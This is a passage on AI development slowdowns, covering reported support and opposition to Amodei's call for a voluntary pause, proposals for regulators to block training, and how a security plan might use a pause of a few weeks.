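A longer slowdown would probably need a rule that binds competitors too. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. Amodei now wants regulators to have the power to block training. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, or to explain why it decided not to. Until a government adopts a binding rule, a security plan should count on a pause of several weeks at most. That is enough time to cut off accounts, fix known flaws and move the newest weights to a better-guarded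 cluster, but work on protections that take longer to build would still have to start before the onset.
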